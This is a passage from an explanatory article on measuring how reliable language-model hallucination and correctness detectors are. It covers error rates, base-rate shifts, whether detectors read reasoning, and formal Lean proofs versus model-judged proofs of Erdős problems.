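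They see the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The connection is loose, because the labels in the game mark statements as false, while human feedback often records only which of two replies a person preferred. Training on such preferences increased the number of confident errors in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Measuring a probe's errors

Researchers validate a probe by running it on claims with known answers, counting the false passes and false fails, and assuming that the same rates will hold elsewhere. To do this for the procedure probe, the user could have the model run a bias check on 100 datasets with logging on, prevent it from running one on another 100, and then ask about all 200 as though it had checked every dataset.

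Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals*, offer a small example with 98 multiple-choice questions from an American exam in prosthodontics, the branch of dentistry that replaces teeth. They asked GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. For each question, they then trained a predictor on the other 97 to judge whether the majority answer was right, using the share of samples that gave that answer and the probability that the model assigned to it.

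In the set-up with the highest precision, the percentages they report imply these counts for GPT-OSS-120B:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (71) | 64 | 7 |
| Wrong answers (27) | 13 | 14 |

The method fails 10% of right answers and passes 48% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.9. Susanto and colleagues conclude that the method is not robust enough for high-stakes use.

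The second rate, the false-pass rate, is also uncertain. It is based on only 27 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 66%. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 wrong answers. A model that errs on 8% of questions would have to answer about 4,800 to make that many mistakes, so validation requires more questions as models improve.

### When the measured rates do not carry over

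Even if a probe's error rates stay the same, its verdicts can mean something different in a new setting, because the share of true claims changes. Take the invented probe that passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones:

| Share of claims that are true | Share true among those that pass | Share true among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 7% | 18% | 1% |

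The first and last rows are realistic. *HalluScan* (2026) found hallucinations in 2.5% of replies to commonsense questions and 93% of replies to scientific ones. It set thresholds for six detection methods on one kind of question and applied them to others. Thresholds set in areas with many hallucinations scored an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such areas, but 0.06 on the commonsense questions. Flagging every reply would have scored about 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones, so a high F1 doesn't show that a detector is good when most replies are wrong.

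If the error rates do hold, there is a correction for a changed share of true claims, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. With a and b as the rates at which a probe passes true and false claims,

share of true claims = (share that pass − b) / (a − b)

If 48% of a new batch pass the invented probe, the estimated share of true claims is (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60, or 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed in a test that it works well when the share of true claims differs between the known and the new material. The formula gives an estimate for the whole batch, which the user can then combine with a and b to judge a single verdict.

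The formula relies on a and b being the same in the new batch. If 30% of the new claims are true but the probe passes 40% of the false ones instead of 30%, then 55% of all the claims will pass and the formula will estimate that 42% are true. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examined what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Moderate differences between the models distorted the estimates, and distorted comparisons between models the most.

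There is good reason to expect such differences, because agreement among samples was strong evidence that LLaMA 3 8B's programs were correct but almost worthless as evidence for Claude 4 Opus's. Changing the prompt may be enough to produce a difference. In Susanto and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right about equally often whether it explained first or answered first, but the predictor's AUROC was 0.82 when it explained first and 0.48 when it answered first. With 98 questions, some of that gap may be due to chance.

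Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, varied the context instead. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling 15 answers to each question under each of three conditions: no supporting passage, a correct one, and one that another model had rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. With the false passage, the models gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly, and their uncertainty stayed low. Someone who tested a detector only on questions without a passage would therefore underestimate how often it accepts wrong answers when the model is given a document that contains a mistake.

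Detectors that use a model's internals have the same problem, often in a worse form. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the methods it tested beat chance outside their training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested a detector based on individual neurons across subjects such as law, finance and science. The detector sometimes scored below chance, and the paper concludes that each subject needs fresh labels. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of many detectors and benchmarks, reports that more labelled training data often makes a detector more accurate on similar material but causes it to transfer less well to other material.

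### Do detectors read the reasoning?

A detector can also succeed on known answers for an unintended reason. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built a detector called RACE for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They noticed that sampled answers can agree while their reasoning conflicts. In one of their examples, three of four answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning behind them diverged and was often inaccurate.

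RACE reduces each piece of reasoning to the steps that lead to the answer, and then adds up four suspicion scores:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | Steps in the main response contradict the reasoning in the other samples |
| Answer uncertainty | The final answers differ, as in semantic entropy |
| Reasoning-answer alignment | The main reasoning makes the sampled answers hard to predict |
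| Internal coherence | The full reasoning mentions many people, places and other entities that the shortened version leaves out |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RACE reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 across the five reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' comparison of its components. Answer uncertainty alone reached 0.74 to 0.78, and reasoning consistency alone reached 0.75 to 0.80. Internal coherence, which treats digressions as a sign of guessing and does not check whether the steps fit together, was a very weak signal. It reached only 0.51 to 0.57 alone, and removing it lowered RACE's AUROC by less than 0.005.

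Wang and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if a second model judged its final answer wrong after comparing it with a reference answer. Their results therefore show that RACE can predict wrong answers, but not whether it does so by detecting bad reasoning.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, devised two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Neither changes the rest of the reasoning, and the labels still record whether the original answer was right. A detector that judges the reasoning should therefore do about equally well in both conditions. Zollicoffer and colleagues ran eight detectors on responses from five models to four sets of questions. RACE often failed the tests, as these AUROCs show:

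| Model and questions | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, tracking swapped objects | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron-30B, tracking swapped objects | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-27B, graduate-level science | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RACE scored 0.24, which means it rated the reasoning behind right answers as more suspect in about three out of four pairs. Semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE for every model, as it had to, because it compares only answers and FORCE makes them all the same.

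TRACT is Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector. It needs no second model and counts features of the wording, such as self-directed questions, words per step, a growing number of hedges, and differences in vocabulary between samples. Its scores barely change between the two conditions, mainly because it ignores the answer announcement. Its accuracy, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across the 20 combinations of model and question set, is a better measure of its usefulness. Zollicoffer and colleagues stress that TRACT does not check proofs and that passing their tests does not show that a detector verifies logical steps. If a model reasoned smoothly to an entrenched error, TRACT would have few signs to detect.

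Reading only the answers is a problem for a user who intends to rely on the reasoning itself, for example to apply the same argument to another case, but not for one who only wants to know whether the answer is right. When Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with its best partner among the other detectors, the average AUROC for each model rose by between 0.05 and 0.20. The two partners that helped most consistently measure agreement between answers.

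### Proofs checked by computer and proofs judged by a model

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the reasoning itself. Mathematicians write a *formal proof* in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. *FormalProofBench* (2026), which tests language models on writing such proofs, points out that a formal proof either compiles or does not, while prose proofs can contain subtle errors that both human and model graders miss. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a typical case in which one intermediate claim is false, so the conclusion is unsupported even though all the later steps are valid and nothing on the surface shows the error.

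A large study of prose proofs shows how far a model's judgment can be from an expert's. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier, a model that reads each proposed solution and judges whether it is correct. The verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians then graded them and reached a definite verdict on 200:

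| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier may still have been fairly good at telling correct answers from flawed ones, because correct answers to open problems are rare. Nobody graded the answers it rejected. If all of those were wrong, it accepted every correct answer and 137 of 625 flawed ones, or 22%, and its acceptance multiplied the odds of correctness by about 4.6. If it rejected some correct answers, the factor was lower. Even a factor of 4.6 only raises odds of 1 to 10 to roughly 1 to 2. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts gave Aletheia 95.1% on an Olympiad-level benchmark of proofs, where solutions are within reach. That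 score did not indicate how many accepted answers to open problems would be correct.

Expert grades are not perfect ground truth either. Most of the mathematicians in the first round were not specialists in the problem and worked quickly. Five graders still disagreed about one proof after discussing it. Four accepted a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems", and the fifth thought it too loose. Expert grading also takes a lot of labor. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark for which thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission, and notes that people must repeat the reviewing for every new system. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a set of expert-graded solutions to test whether models could take over such grading, which still relies mainly on experts.

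*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids the cost by accepting only formal proofs. This requirement narrows the choice of problems, because mathematicians must be able to state each one with the definitions in Lean's library or short additions to them. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems. Feng and colleagues add that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which leaves a model with fewer known results to build on.

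Formal checking can also reject correct proofs when they are first written in prose. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates written proofs into Lean and checks them. In its user studies, the system accepted very few flawed or incomplete proofs, but of 56 fully correct ones, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. A failure may come from the translation rather than the mathematics, so it is much weaker evidence than a pass.

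Passing a formal check establishes only the formal statement. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems had appeared in a 2012 Chinese team-selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was correct, but novelty is a separate claim, and the ground truth for it is the literature. In Feng and colleagues' study, the number of solutions that seemed both new and Aletheia's own fell from nine to four as people looked further.

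The formal statement may also express the wrong problem. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to Erdős problem 75 as the database stated it. Outside experts then found that the wording, though copied accurately from one of Erdős's own papers, did not express the problem he had meant. The Lean kernel would accept a proof of that statement like any other, so a mathematician still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and decide whether it expresses the intended problem.
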